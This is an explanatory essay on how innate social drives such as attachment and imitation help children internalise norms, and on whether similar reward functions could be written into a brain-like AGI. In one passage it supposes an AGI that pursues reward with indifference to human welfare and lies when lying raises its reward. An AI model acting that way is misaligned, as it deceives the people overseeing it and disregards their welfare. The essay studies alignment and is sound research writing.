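# Innate social drives in moral upbringing, and whether a brain-like AGI could be given them

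## What upbringing assumes about the child

Innate social drives are inborn tendencies that make other people matter to a child. They include staying close to particular adults, copying what people do, wanting approval, and finding another person's distress unpleasant. These drives partly explain why children adopt the moral norms of the people who raise them. Some AI safety researchers now ask whether programmers could write similar drives into a machine, so that it would learn norms from an upbringing much as a child does.

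A three-year-old hits another child to take a toy truck from him. The other child cries, and a parent kneels down and says, "No hitting. Look, you've hurt him." Parents correct children this way every day. It takes many repetitions, but with most children it eventually works.

When a parent frowns and says, "Look, you've hurt him," the child has to understand the words, but she also has to care about the parent, or the words won't matter to her. Adults teach by example too, as when a parent is angry but doesn't hit anyone, and a child learns from this only if she pays attention to adults. The frown has to feel bad in itself, rather than just warn her that someone may take a toy away. The other child's crying must also already bother her at least a little, because "Look, you've hurt him" points out the harm without giving her a reason to mind it.

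The telling-off did not create any of this in the child. Three years of earlier care may have strengthened it, but that care also depended on the child being disposed to respond.

### Drives, rewards and norms

A norm is a rule of behaviour that the members of a group expect one another to follow, such as not hitting. Internalising a norm means coming to follow it because one accepts it, and not only because someone is watching. Parents want their children to internalise norms. A child who stops hitting only while the parent is in the room has learned something about the parent but has not internalised the norm.

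The engineering side of the question uses terms from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a score. The reward function scores what is happening as good or bad, and so shapes what the system comes to want. The system acts, receives a score, and adjusts itself to better predict which situations and plans will score well. It then uses those predictions to choose among plans. The score is therefore different from what the system wants. For a child who hits, a parent's frown is unpleasant when it comes, and after enough frowns, the thought of hitting starts to seem like a bad plan.

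In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, identifies the human reward function with our innate drives. An innate drive here is an inborn circuit that produces reward or punishment in certain situations, such as eating when hungry or being smiled at. His *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025) describes one group of neurons in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, that seems to respond to undernourishment by producing the sensation of hunger, starting to reward the rest of the brain for getting food, and turning down fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. Byrnes expects to find comparable circuits behind social feelings, though nobody has yet mapped one in humans in that much detail.

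He accordingly divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which makes up more than 90% of the brain, includes the cortex, the striatum and the amygdala. It starts with little useful content and learns from scratch. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is mostly hardwired and supplies the drives. An essay in the magazine Asterisk about his work compares squirrels, which learn to bury nuts, with humans, who learn to deceive one another. The learning parts of their brains have much the same structure, so on this account the difference comes largely from what the steering subsystem rewards.

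Imprinting in goslings is a simple case of the two parts working together. The readiness to fix on an object is innate, and experience determines which object. About 13 to 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object nearby and then follows it around. The object is nearly always its mother, but it can be a boot or a box. Byrnes sketches how a brain could do this, but says he has not read the imprinting literature deeply enough to know whether the sketch is right.

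The division itself is also a hypothesis. Some evidence fits it. The Asterisk essay cites a 2023 *Nature* study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put many special-purpose circuits there. But a count of cell types cannot show which drives those circuits produce, or whether a wish for approval is among them, and the essay calls the theory far from validated in its details.

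The hypothalamus also has to respond to thoughts such as "She is disappointed in me." That thought is a pattern in the child's learning subsystem, built up from her own experience, and it will sit in a different set of neurons in every child. The hypothalamus has no concept of disappointment and no list of where to look for one. The problem is how a fixed circuit can respond to a learned concept that carries no label. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem and has proposed a circuit that would get around it. Anyone who wants to build social drives into a learning machine faces the same problem.

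### Where the question came from

Charles Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874), thought it highly probable that any animal with strong social instincts, including parental and filial affection, would acquire a conscience once its intellect came near the human level. He argued that social instincts make an animal enjoy company, feel some sympathy and help its fellows. Once its mind is developed, it keeps recalling its past actions. An impulse such as hunger or anger is strong but brief, and hard to recall vividly afterwards, while the social instinct is always present, so an animal that gave in to the impulse looks back with dissatisfaction. In the case of the truck, the child soon stops wanting it, but the other child is still a playmate. Language then lets the group state what it expects, and habit makes compliance easier.

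Darwin added that regard for other people's praise and blame depends on sympathy, which he called the "foundation-stone" of the social instinct. He suspected that the pleasure of company grew out of the affection between parents and young, since this pleasure seems to develop where the young stay long with their parents. John Stuart Mill had seemed to give learning a larger role. In a letter to his father from about April 1871, in the Darwin Correspondence Project, William Darwin reported that Mill treated social feeling in humans as largely a product of association and intellect.

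Darwin thought that other social animals could arrive at a morality different from ours. If people grew up under the conditions of hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would surely find a milder solution. Darwin doubted it, and pointed to human societies that practised infanticide. Their disagreement matters for machines because it concerns whether intelligence corrects innate drives or just serves them. If Darwin was right, a designer who gives a machine the wrong drives cannot count on its intelligence to correct them.

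The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) suggested writing a program for a child's mind and educating it. He estimated that writing one for an adult mind directly would take about sixty people fifty years. He hoped that the child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the program would be short. It would learn from reward and punishment signals, with whatever came just before a reward becoming more likely to recur and whatever came just before a punishment becoming less likely. He had taught one simple machine a few things this way, but admitted that his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

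Turing also explained why reward and punishment can only be part of teaching. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, each reward or punishment gives the pupil at most one bit of information, because the signal has only two possible values. Twenty of them can therefore distinguish at most about a million possibilities (2 to the power of 20). A child who had to learn a poem this way, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. The pupil therefore also needs "unemotional" channels, above all language. A parent who says "No hitting" uses both kinds at once, punishing the child through tone and explaining in words what the punishment is for.

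In one version of Turing's scheme, the machine holds as an established fact that everything the teacher says is true, and it is built to carry out any command that it classes as well established. So when the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine starts its homework. The machine does not start out very blank, because Turing built in deference to the teacher before the first lesson.

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, named the mistake of overlooking that sort of built-in machinery the Detached Lever Fallacy. The name comes from a science-fiction story in which a crew takes the lever that lets an alien ship pass through solid matter and installs it in their own ship, where it absurdly still works. Yudkowsky compares a loving upbringing to that lever, because kindness in the home works only on a creature built to respond to it. He points out that an animal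 that grows thick fur in cold weather needs more genetic equipment than one that always has thick fur, since it must also sense the cold and connect that sense to its coat. Yet an onlooker who sees the fur grow when the cold arrives credits the cold. People similarly notice parenting, which varies between families, and overlook the machinery that responds to it, which is much the same in nearly every child.

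Yudkowsky then concluded that programming a machine to be kind whatever happens would be easier than programming it to become kind if someone raises it well. This is less convincing, because a machine that learns about the world from scratch starts with no idea of a person or of harm for its programmers to attach kindness to. Even to make it unconditionally kind, they would need some mechanism to find those ideas after the machine had learned them.

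The philosopher Nick Bostrom described that mechanism in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in discussing how to get an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, which he called the value-loading problem. Copying the human mechanism was one of several options. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists others, including coding values by hand, selecting agents by artificial evolution, and installing temporary goals to be replaced later. Bostrom observed that human genes contain no concept of a person or of well-being. A child acquires both concepts, and something inborn must then cause values to form around them rather than around other concepts, such as that of a flowerpot.

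He thought that closely imitating this process was unpromising, for two reasons. Evolution took a very long time to produce the mechanism, and repeating its work might be hard. The mechanism is also presumably fitted to the human brain and so would be of no use in a machine with a different design. If researchers could copy a brain faithfully enough for the mechanism to fit, they might as well copy the brain of an adult who already had decent values. He left open the possibility that a looser, more artificial substitute could work, and might even improve on human nature.

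Ernest Davis, a computer scientist whose reply the guide *Superintelligence 20* reprints, thought Bostrom had exaggerated the difficulty. An AI able to manipulate people would have to understand their morality, and once it did, he saw no great technical obstacle to making it comply. He suggested telling it to do nothing that most of a chosen set of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. Davis is persuasive about understanding, but an AI could know exactly what its makers meant and still be indifferent to it, just as many three-year-olds can recite the rule about hitting while breaking it.

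### Writing the reward function

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical general AI that learns as the brain is thought to, by continual reinforcement learning with a model of the world. Its programmers write the reward function. Nobody has publicly shown such a system. If someone built one, Bostrom's second reason would be much weaker, because the machine would learn in a way that resembles ours closely enough that something like our drives might work in it. His first reason would still hold, because the programmers would still have to find out what evolution built into the human brain.

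Byrnes imagines that a research group has worked out how the cortex produces intelligence and already has a powerful system running. The system pursues its reward with complete indifference to human welfare, and lies when lying increases its reward. The group knows this and asks him what reward function to write instead. The programmers can put any reward function they like in the source code, and Byrnes considers that choice by far the most important point at which they can intervene. They also control the training, including any upbringing the system gets.

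His candidate drives are Sympathy Reward, which makes a friend's pleasure rewarding and a friend's displeasure punishing, and Approval Reward, which does the same when the friend's feeling is about oneself. He would leave out some parts of human nature, such as enjoyment of an enemy's suffering, teenage angst and a thirst for status. He also does not assume that the same drives would have the same results in a machine, which would not grow up in a human body or at human speed. He describes many of the ideas as new to him and badly in need of scrutiny, and he thinks the scenario as a whole would probably end in human extinction.

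Today's language models acquired their human-like conduct differently. Developers first train them to predict enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people, which already gives them much of the human way of talking and reasoning. They then use reinforcement learning. In 2016 the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared machine learning to a cake, with prediction as the cake, learning from labelled examples as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, part of a course on training language models, applies the comparison to current systems, but adds that reinforcement learning may now take up a much larger share of the computing in models trained to act as agents.

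Byrnes argues in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) that LLMs still get most of their abilities from imitation. One of his reasons is close to Turing's point about the poem: a model can learn something from every token (a word or piece of a word) of text it imitates, but it needs orders of magnitude more tokens to learn anything new through reinforcement learning. Developers keep adding reinforcement learning, so its share of the models' abilities may grow.

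A language model that objects to hitting learned the objection from what many people had written, so it never needed to care about a parent's disapproval. A brain-like AGI could read the same text and learn what people think about hitting, but whether it cared would depend on its reward function and its later experiences. Byrnes expects AI development to eventually produce brain-like AGI. Many researchers expect language models to reach AGI without a brain-like design, and the essay in Asterisk concedes that if they are right, his model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety.

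## Attachment: why a child cares about particular adults

When a three-year-old hits another child, her mother's frown probably bothers her more than a stranger's would. Part of the reason is attachment, a young child's tendency to stay close to a few particular adults and go to them for comfort.

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby, who developed attachment theory from the 1950s on, described attachment as a control system, like a thermostat that compares a room's temperature with a setting and runs the heating until they match. Bowlby thought that a child's brain does something similar with her distance from her caregiver. Pain, tiredness, illness, a loud noise or the caregiver's leaving all shrink the distance she will tolerate. She then cries, reaches or follows until she is close enough. If she is a little uneasy, seeing her caregiver across the room may be enough, but if she is badly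 frightened, she needs her caregiver to hold her. After that she goes back to playing.

Such a system needs a target. In the first weeks a baby accepts comfort from almost anyone. In the second half of the first year she begins to protest when certain people leave and becomes wary of strangers. Bowlby believed that these bonds form most readily in a sensitive period early in life, an idea he took partly from research on birds.

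### A template that experience completes

Domestic chicks imprint as goslings do. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) reviews a long series of experiments on chicks, which suggest that they have an inborn preference and a separate learning process.

The inborn preference is rough. Chicks that have never seen a hen will approach a stuffed jungle fowl if someone has handled them a little beforehand. The head and neck attract them most. But they will also approach a stuffed duck, or even a stuffed polecat, which is a predator.

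To study the learning, experimenters left chicks for 15 minutes or an hour with either a red box or a blue cylinder, both rotating and lit from inside. They later let each chick choose between the two objects and measured the percentage of its approach that went to the familiar one. A score of 50 means no preference and 100 a complete one. Fifteen minutes produced a preference that lasted at least two days, and an hour produced about the same score. Showing the chicks the other object on the second day weakened their original preference, but less so after the longer training.

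Chicks imprint more strongly on objects they already tend to approach, according to *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*, so the inborn preference helps steer the learning. But the preference and the learning depend on different mechanisms. As McCabe reports, a neurotoxin that impairs imprinting leaves the inborn preference intact. Removing one small region of the forebrain on both sides before training prevents imprinting entirely. Imprinting is also limited to a sensitive period, which thyroid hormones help control. Extra hormone cannot extend this period beyond about ten days after hatching.

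Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* sketches a gosling's brain with a similar division. A crude image detector in the steering subsystem responds to anything that looks roughly like a mother. When it detects one during the window, it sends a training signal to a predictor in the learning subsystem, which learns to give a high score to whatever is in view. After the window closes, the training signal stops permanently and the predictor keeps its settings. The steering subsystem then rewards the gosling for being near whatever scores highly, and for planning to get near it. This avoids the symbol grounding problem in one simple case, because the predictor's output arrives on a fixed line that the hardwired circuit can read.

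The chick experiments suggest that the real process is more gradual. Exposure to a second object can weaken a chick's preference for the first, and chicks go through a stage of preferring things slightly different from what they know. McCabe suggests that this stage helps them learn what one individual looks like from several angles.

Human newborns attend to face-like patterns, and researchers have proposed that a separate process then learns individual faces. The idea came directly from the work on chicks, though McCabe cautions against naive comparisons between such distant species. A human bond also takes months to form and depends on much more than appearance.

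### What the drive is for, and what satisfies it

Many psychologists once thought that babies love their mothers because mothers feed them. In the 1950s the American psychologist Harry Harlow tested this by taking eight newborn rhesus monkeys from their mothers and giving each one two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. Four got their milk from the wire mother and four from the cloth mother. Both groups spent most of the day on the cloth mother and little time on the wire one, and they ran to the cloth mother when a mechanical toy frightened them. If feeding had created the bond, the infants that drank from the wire mother should have clung to it.

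Eight monkeys is a small sample, but the difference was very large and showed that soft contact mattered more than milk. But soft contact did not make up for a real mother. As adults, monkeys that Harlow raised without one often could not mate normally and neglected or attacked their own young.

In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found neurons in mice that may explain part of this. They housed adult female mice alone for up to five days and then reunited them with their siblings. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time she then spent with her siblings, much as a hungrier animal eats more. An hour together was enough to satisfy the need built up over five days.

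The team recorded from the medial preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus. One group of neurons, the isolation neurons, was active while a mouse was alone and stopped firing when company arrived. Another group, the reunion neurons, became active on reunion and inhibited the isolation neurons. When the researchers used light to activate the isolation neurons, mice sought company even if they had been living in a group. Mice also avoided the chamber where this happened, which suggests that the activation felt unpleasant. Activating the reunion neurons made isolated mice less eager for company, and mice preferred the chamber where that happened.

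Touch was the main signal of company. Mice that could hear and smell their siblings through a perforated divider still behaved as if they had been alone. Liu and colleagues then borrowed Harlow's idea and let isolated mice run through a tunnel lined with soft cloth. Thirty crossings reduced their need for company, but crossing a bare tunnel did not. The soft touch quietened more than 90% of the isolation neurons and excited about 35% of the reunion neurons.

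This is strong evidence for an inborn social drive in the hypothalamus, because the team could turn the behaviour up and down by controlling the neurons. The circuit also has the on-and-off pattern that Bowlby described. But the subjects were adult mice seeking the company of siblings, so the experiments do not explain how an infant comes to want one particular caregiver. Also, the preference for cloth appeared in a strain that is very sensitive to isolation but not in a less sensitive one.

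### Measuring attachment in children

Mary Ainsworth, a psychologist who had studied with Bowlby, devised the standard test of attachment, the Strange Situation. A child of about one goes with a caregiver into an unfamiliar room. The caregiver leaves and comes back, and a stranger spends time with the child. Observers watch how the child explores, whether she seeks contact and how easily she calms down, especially when the caregiver returns.

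A securely attached child explores while her caregiver is there and takes comfort when the caregiver returns. An avoidant child ignores the returning caregiver. A resistant child tries to get close but will not settle. Mary Main and her colleagues later added a disorganised category, for children who show brief, odd behaviour, as if their way of coping had broken down. *The first 20,000 strange situation procedures* (2023) pooled more than 285 studies of 20,720 child-parent pairs. Of the children, 51.6% were classified as secure, 14.7% as avoidant, 10.2% as resistant and 23.5% as disorganised, and these proportions did not differ between mothers and fathers.

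An insecure child is still attached. Nearly every child in an ordinary family is attached to a caregiver, and the categories describe how the child uses that caregiver. Care affects which category a child falls into. Madigan, Deneault and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of .25 between children's security and their caregivers' sensitivity, meaning how well caregivers notice and respond to a child's signals. That correlation accounts for about 6% of the differences in security between children.

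### The Bucharest trial

It would be unethical to take children from their families to see whether attachment still forms, but Romania's institutions already held many children whose parents had abandoned them at or soon after birth. These children lived in large groups with staff on rotating shifts. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, moved some of them into families.

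The researchers considered all 187 children under 31 months old in six institutions and excluded 51, for reasons such as genetic syndromes. They drew numbers from a hat to assign the remaining 136 equally to foster care or care as usual. They also recruited 72 children from Bucharest families who had never lived in an institution. Foster care barely existed in the city, so the project created a network of 56 foster homes and supported the foster parents. Some children in the usual-care group later moved to families, because Romanian officials kept control of placements. The researchers still counted every child in their original group, which would tend to make the benefit of foster care look smaller.

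Before the assignment, when the children were about 22 months old on average, the team tested each with a favourite caregiver or one who knew the child well. Coders who did not know where a child lived scored attachment from 1 (no sign of it) to 5 (fully formed). *The Effects of Psychosocial Deprivation on Attachment* (Fox, Nelson and Zeanah, 2017) reports that every child in the family group scored 5, but only 3% of those in institutions did. Attachment researchers had expected infants to attach to somebody, even to an abusive adult. The baseline paper, *Attachment in Institutionalized and Community Children in Romania* (Zeanah, 2005), linked children's failure to attach fully with the quality of care they received.

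At 42 months, 49.2% of the foster group were securely attached, compared with 17.5% of the usual-care group. Because children were assigned to the groups at random, this is good evidence that family care caused the difference. Children who joined a family before 24 months were significantly more likely to be secure than those who joined one later.

*A Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Foster Care and Institutional Care for Children* followed two kinds of disturbance in the same children up to the age of eight. A withdrawn child has no preferred caregiver and seldom seeks or accepts comfort. An indiscriminate child is not shy with strangers and will go off with them. The team interviewed caregivers and scored withdrawn signs from 0 to 10 and indiscriminate signs from 0 to 6. The average scores were:

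| Signs and group | Baseline | 30 months | 42 months | 54 months | 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn: usual care | 2.71 | 2.34 | 2.08 | 1.92 | 1.52 |
| Withdrawn: foster care | 2.39 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Withdrawn: never in an institution | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Indiscriminate: usual care | 2.56 | 2.09 | 2.00 | 2.22 | 1.38 |
| Indiscriminate: foster care | 2.61 | 1.61 | 1.16 | 1.45 | 0.55 |
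| Indiscriminate: never in an institution | 1.60 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The foster children's withdrawn behaviour had mostly disappeared by 30 months of age, after an average of only eight months with their foster families. It made no difference whether they had moved before or after 24 months. Indiscriminate behaviour was more persistent. Children who moved before 24 months showed less of it than those who moved later when assessed at 30 and 54 months, but not at 42 months or eight years.

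Caregivers' reports can be biased, so when the children were 54 months old, the team also sent an unfamiliar woman to their homes to ask each child to leave with her. Children who had lived in institutions left with her more often than those who had always lived in families, and the foster group's rate fell between those of the usual-care and family groups.

Fewer of the children who moved to families later were secure, but these results do not show a sharp cutoff at age two. Nearly all the children had entered an institution around birth, so those who moved later had also endured more deprivation, and by 42 months they had spent less time with their new families. Age at the move, deprivation or time with the new family could each explain the difference. The children could clearly still form a bond after almost two years with hardly any chance to do so, but their wariness of strangers was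 harder to restore.

### Does attachment make children behave better?

If attachment helps parents pass on norms, securely attached children should behave somewhat better, and on average they do. *The significance of insecure attachment and disorganization* (2010) combined 69 samples totalling 5,947 children. Insecure children scored 0.31 of a standard deviation higher on conduct problems such as aggression, which means that a randomly chosen insecure child would have more problems than a randomly chosen secure child about 59% of the time. The gap was largest for disorganised children (0.34) and much smaller for avoidant (0.12) and resistant (0.11) ones.

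Secure attachment also predicts kindness to a similar degree. *A meta-analysis of child-parent attachment in early childhood and prosociality* (Deneault, Hammond and Madigan, 2022) found a correlation of .19 between security with the mother and behaviour such as helping and sharing, across 35 studies. The correlation for fathers was .11, based on only six studies.

Even these modest numbers may be too high. Nivison, Caldo and colleagues (2023), in *The Predictive Validity of the Strange Situation Procedure*, point to signs of publication bias and to how small most of the averaged studies were, typically around 50 children. They published their analysis plan in advance and then examined two large American studies that had followed children for decades. In the larger one, with 1,191 children, attachment at 15 months correlated with later social competence at only .06 to .09, and with conduct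 problems at −.01 to −.08. In the smaller one, with 220 children from poorer families, the correlation with teachers' ratings of social competence was .20, but it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for family background and the child's sex and ethnicity.

A single test at 15 months is a rough measure of attachment, and combining three early tests in the larger study raised the correlation with teachers' ratings of social competence to .23. But direct observations of the mother's sensitivity predicted those ratings better, at .29. In the smaller study, attachment also predicted school achievement at least as well as it predicted social behaviour, which Nivison and colleagues had not expected. These results make it hard to credit the bond itself for the children's social behaviour, because the correlations cannot separate its effect from those of parenting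 and genes. A patient mother may raise a secure child, but she may also read to her every night and explain why hitting is wrong. She also passes on her genes, and if a calm temperament is partly inherited, her child may hit less often whatever the state of their attachment.

The Bucharest trial avoids some of this problem because it assigned children to foster care or usual care at random, regardless of their genes. Researchers later measured the children's callous-unemotional traits, a pattern of low guilt, low empathy and shallow feeling that is closely related to morality. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* reports that parents' ratings at age 12 showed no significant difference in average scores between the groups, but children in usual care were 7.2 times more likely to score above a cut-off for high traits. The effect was stronger in boys, and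 was partly explained, statistically, by how caregivers had responded to the boys' distress at 42 months, but not by caregivers' warmth. Because the benefit appeared at the cut-off but not in the average, the evidence is only suggestive. Foster care also changed almost everything about a child's life, so the trial cannot show that attachment produced the benefit.

The studies also measure how children behave, not whether they have internalised a norm. The evidence that children form bonds with particular caregivers is much stronger than the evidence that those bonds make them good.

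### What an engineer would copy

To make a machine attach to particular people, its designers would first need to give it a detector for possible caregivers. The chick's detector is crude enough to accept a polecat, but it works because the animal nearest a newly hatched chick is usually its mother. Designers could also control whom a machine met at first, but if it had access to the internet, it would soon encounter millions of people and recordings of people, and such a crude detector would be of little use.

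The machine would also need a learning window and a rule for whom it can become attached to. Byrnes's gosling attaches to whatever is in view, while children seem to need someone who responds to them repeatedly. His second, more tentative sketch comes closer to this. In it, a hardwired circuit makes a child afraid of unfamiliar adults by default, until enough pleasant time with one of them teaches her to expect comfort from that person. This might also explain why some children in Bucharest were indiscriminate with adults. Because the staff changed constantly, the children could have learned that unknown adults are generally harmless, though the trial did not test that explanation.

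The reward for closeness has to fade once the machine is close enough to its caregiver, or it would follow the caregiver around and do nothing else. A machine without a body would need a substitute for touch, and the designers would have to choose one that is hard to fake, since even a cloth-lined tunnel partly satisfied an isolated mouse's need for company.

If the predictor never updated after the window closed, as in Byrnes's gosling, a stranger could not win the machine over later, but a bad first attachment would be permanent. Leaving the window partly open would allow a correction, but it would also give a stranger another chance to win the machine over. Children bond with abusive parents too, so this machinery does not check whether a caregiver is worth attaching to. The designers would have to choose the caregiver themselves.

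If the machine's window for forming attachments never opened, or no suitable person appeared while it was open, the machine might resemble the withdrawn children in Bucharest and seek comfort from nobody. Many of those children recovered within months of joining a family, but only because they could still form attachments.

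## Imitation: why a child copies what people do

Young children spend much of the day watching the adults they stay close to, and they copy a lot of what they see. They can copy an outcome, an action or a rule. Suppose a girl sees her older brother get a toy truck from a high shelf by politely asking their father for it. If she copies only the outcome, she may climb on a chair to get the truck. If she copies the action, she asks her father in the same words. She may also copy a rule, in which case she concludes that people are supposed to ask, and she complains when another child climbs up and grabs the truck.

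Psychologists distinguish emulation, which is copying an outcome, from imitation, which is copying an action. Parents who want a child to stop hitting need her to pick up the rule against it, because hitting is often a quick way to get a toy truck.

### Copying steps that do nothing

*Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (Call, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2005) separated outcomes from actions with a tube that opened in two ways. Some subjects saw the movements without the tube opening, and others saw only the opened tube. Chimpanzees mainly reproduced the result, while children often reproduced the movements.

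In a better-known experiment with a puzzle box, *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) tested 12 chimpanzees aged two to six at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four at nurseries in Scotland. A person removed a bolt from the top of the box and poked a stick into the hole underneath, which did nothing because a barrier inside blocked the stick. Then she opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a reward, which was food for the chimpanzees and a sticker for the children. One version of the box was opaque and hid the barrier, and the other was clear. Every subject tried each version three times.

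The researchers counted how often the stick went into the useless top hole, as a share of all the times a subject inserted it. The median shares were:

| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees mostly dropped the useless step once they could see that it did nothing, but the children kept it, even though the experimenter had left the room and told them she could not see them. The comparison is not entirely fair, because only the children were copying their own species. Still, *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a 2023 review, found no evidence that apes copy steps they can see are useless, though it disputes several other supposed differences between apes and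 children.

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, named this behaviour overimitation and tried hard to stop it. They first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot useless steps. In one example, the experimenter tapped a jar with a feather, unscrewed the lid and took out a toy dinosaur. He praised children who said the feather was unnecessary. He then opened an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, adding a useless step, and left the child alone with it.

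Children who had watched the demonstration had 147 times higher odds of using the useless mechanism on one object than children who had not watched it. On two other objects, their odds were 22 and 5 times higher. Children who had done best in the training copied just as much as the rest.

The experimenter then told the children that the study was over and asked them to help him by checking whether the toys were back inside. He was in a hurry, so they had a reason to be quick. On two of the objects, they copied the useless step about as often as before. On the third they copied it less often, but still about four times as often as children who had never seen it. The team warned another 29 children that the experimenter might do something "silly and extra" and told them to do only what they had to. These children copied as much as those who had not been warned.

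Lyons and his co-authors concluded that the children had misunderstood the objects. They argued that when an adult deliberately handles an unfamiliar object, a child automatically assumes that every step helps to make it work. In support of this, the children rarely copied the useless step when it involved a separate piece that did not touch the part holding the toy. If this explanation is right, overimitation is a mistake about mechanics and needs no social drive.

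Later findings suggest that confusion about how an object works is not the whole explanation. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, used familiar objects, which left little room for confusion. Of 94 children aged five to eight, 62% copied a useless step at least once in five trials, and those who copied a step rated it as sillier than those who did not. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) describe earlier work in which children protested when someone left out a step that the children knew was unnecessary.

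People copy useless steps even when they have no experimenter to please. Whiten and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, set up a transparent puzzle box at a zoo, where visitors did not know they were in an experiment. After a demonstration, 84 of 100 visitors, adults as well as children, performed the useless steps, compared with 18 of 121 in a control group.

Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues reviewed 54 studies in *'Over-imitation'* and concluded that people copy partly to learn how things work and partly for social reasons, and that the balance depends on the situation. They also warn that playful experiments probably raise the rates of copying, since children lose nothing by adding an unnecessary step and may think the adult wants to see it. The social reasons matter more for moral upbringing, because a rule against hitting has no hidden mechanism for a child to misunderstand.

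### From copying to rules

A child can copy someone faithfully without thinking that anyone else ought to do the same. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a normative explanation of overimitation, in which the child takes the demonstration as a rule for everyone. If so, we would expect her to object when someone else breaks it.

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tested this with 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds. An adult showed them invented games, including "daxing", which meant using a stick to push a block across a board and into a gutter. A puppet named Max then said he would dax too, but he tipped the board so the block slid into the gutter. Three-year-olds often objected with remarks like "It does not go like this!" They seldom objected if the adult had earlier presented tipping the board as just another thing to do. The two-year-olds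 also protested more when Max broke the rules, but mostly by telling him what to do, without saying there was a right way.

In a second experiment, all the children learned the game, and only Max's announcement varied. Three-year-olds protested far more when he said he was joining the game than when he said he would do something else, though his movements were the same. They applied the rule only to players, so simply disliking what he did cannot explain their protests.

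The adult in these experiments had named the game and shown how it went, giving the children a strong hint that it had rules. In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) removed that hint. They showed 64 three-year-olds an adult who handled new objects either as if he knew them well or as if he were improvising. He demonstrated the action to some children, while others happened to see him doing it at another table. In each of four tasks, the child then watched Max do something different with the objects.

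Children protested in an average of 2.5 of the four tasks when the adult had seemed to know the objects, and in 1.1 when he had seemed to improvise. Whether he was teaching made no difference. Even in tasks where children had copied him exactly, they protested 70% of the time after a confident demonstration and 42% of the time after an improvised one. This suggests the difference did not arise only because children copied the confident adult more and then defended what they had done.

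In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016), Schmidt and other colleagues found that three-year-olds inferred and enforced a rule even when the adult had done nothing to suggest there was one.

Children also enforce rules they have made up themselves. Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026), in *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously*, asked 128 five-year-olds and 64 three-year-olds to invent a way to play with a toy, then had a new puppet play with it differently. Both age groups protested, but the three-year-olds did so less often. The five-year-olds protested about as much whether they had invented and played the game alone or with others.

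*Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) questions how much such protests reveal about children's understanding of norms. The result with solitary games somewhat supports this doubt, because no group had agreed on the rule those children were defending. Perhaps three-year-olds treat almost any deliberate way of doing something as the right way, and only later learn that some rules belong to a group.

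This tendency still helps parents, who could never state every rule they want a child to follow. But the child may also pick up rules that nobody meant to teach. A boy who sees his father hit someone in an argument may conclude that this is how people settle arguments. The experiments used games in which nobody got hurt, so they cannot show how readily children would adopt a rule that harms someone.

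### Whom children copy

A person's familiarity, age and trustworthiness all influence whether children copy them, according to *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*. Li and her co-authors report that children are also more likely to adopt a method if several people use it than if only one does.

Prestige has a similar effect. Maciej Chudek and colleagues (2012) showed three- and four-year-olds two adults. Bystanders watched one adult for ten seconds and ignored the other. The children's odds of then learning from the watched adult were more than twice their odds of learning from the ignored one. Small children cannot easily judge who is skilled, but they can see whom other people watch. They may also copy such people to win their approval.

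None of these cues identifies good people. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021) found that children copied kind and unkind people equally often at first, and began to prefer the kind ones only once they knew the task had more than one solution. Older children may also stop copying their parents. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds tend to take their norms from 17-year-olds and ignore those of 40-year-olds.

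### Is imitation inborn?

In 1977 the psychologists Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues or opened their mouths. They later reported the same in babies less than three days old. This was surprising because a baby cannot see her own face, so to copy a tongue movement she has to work out which of her muscles would produce what she sees. If newborns can do this, they must have some inborn way of matching other people's movements to their own.

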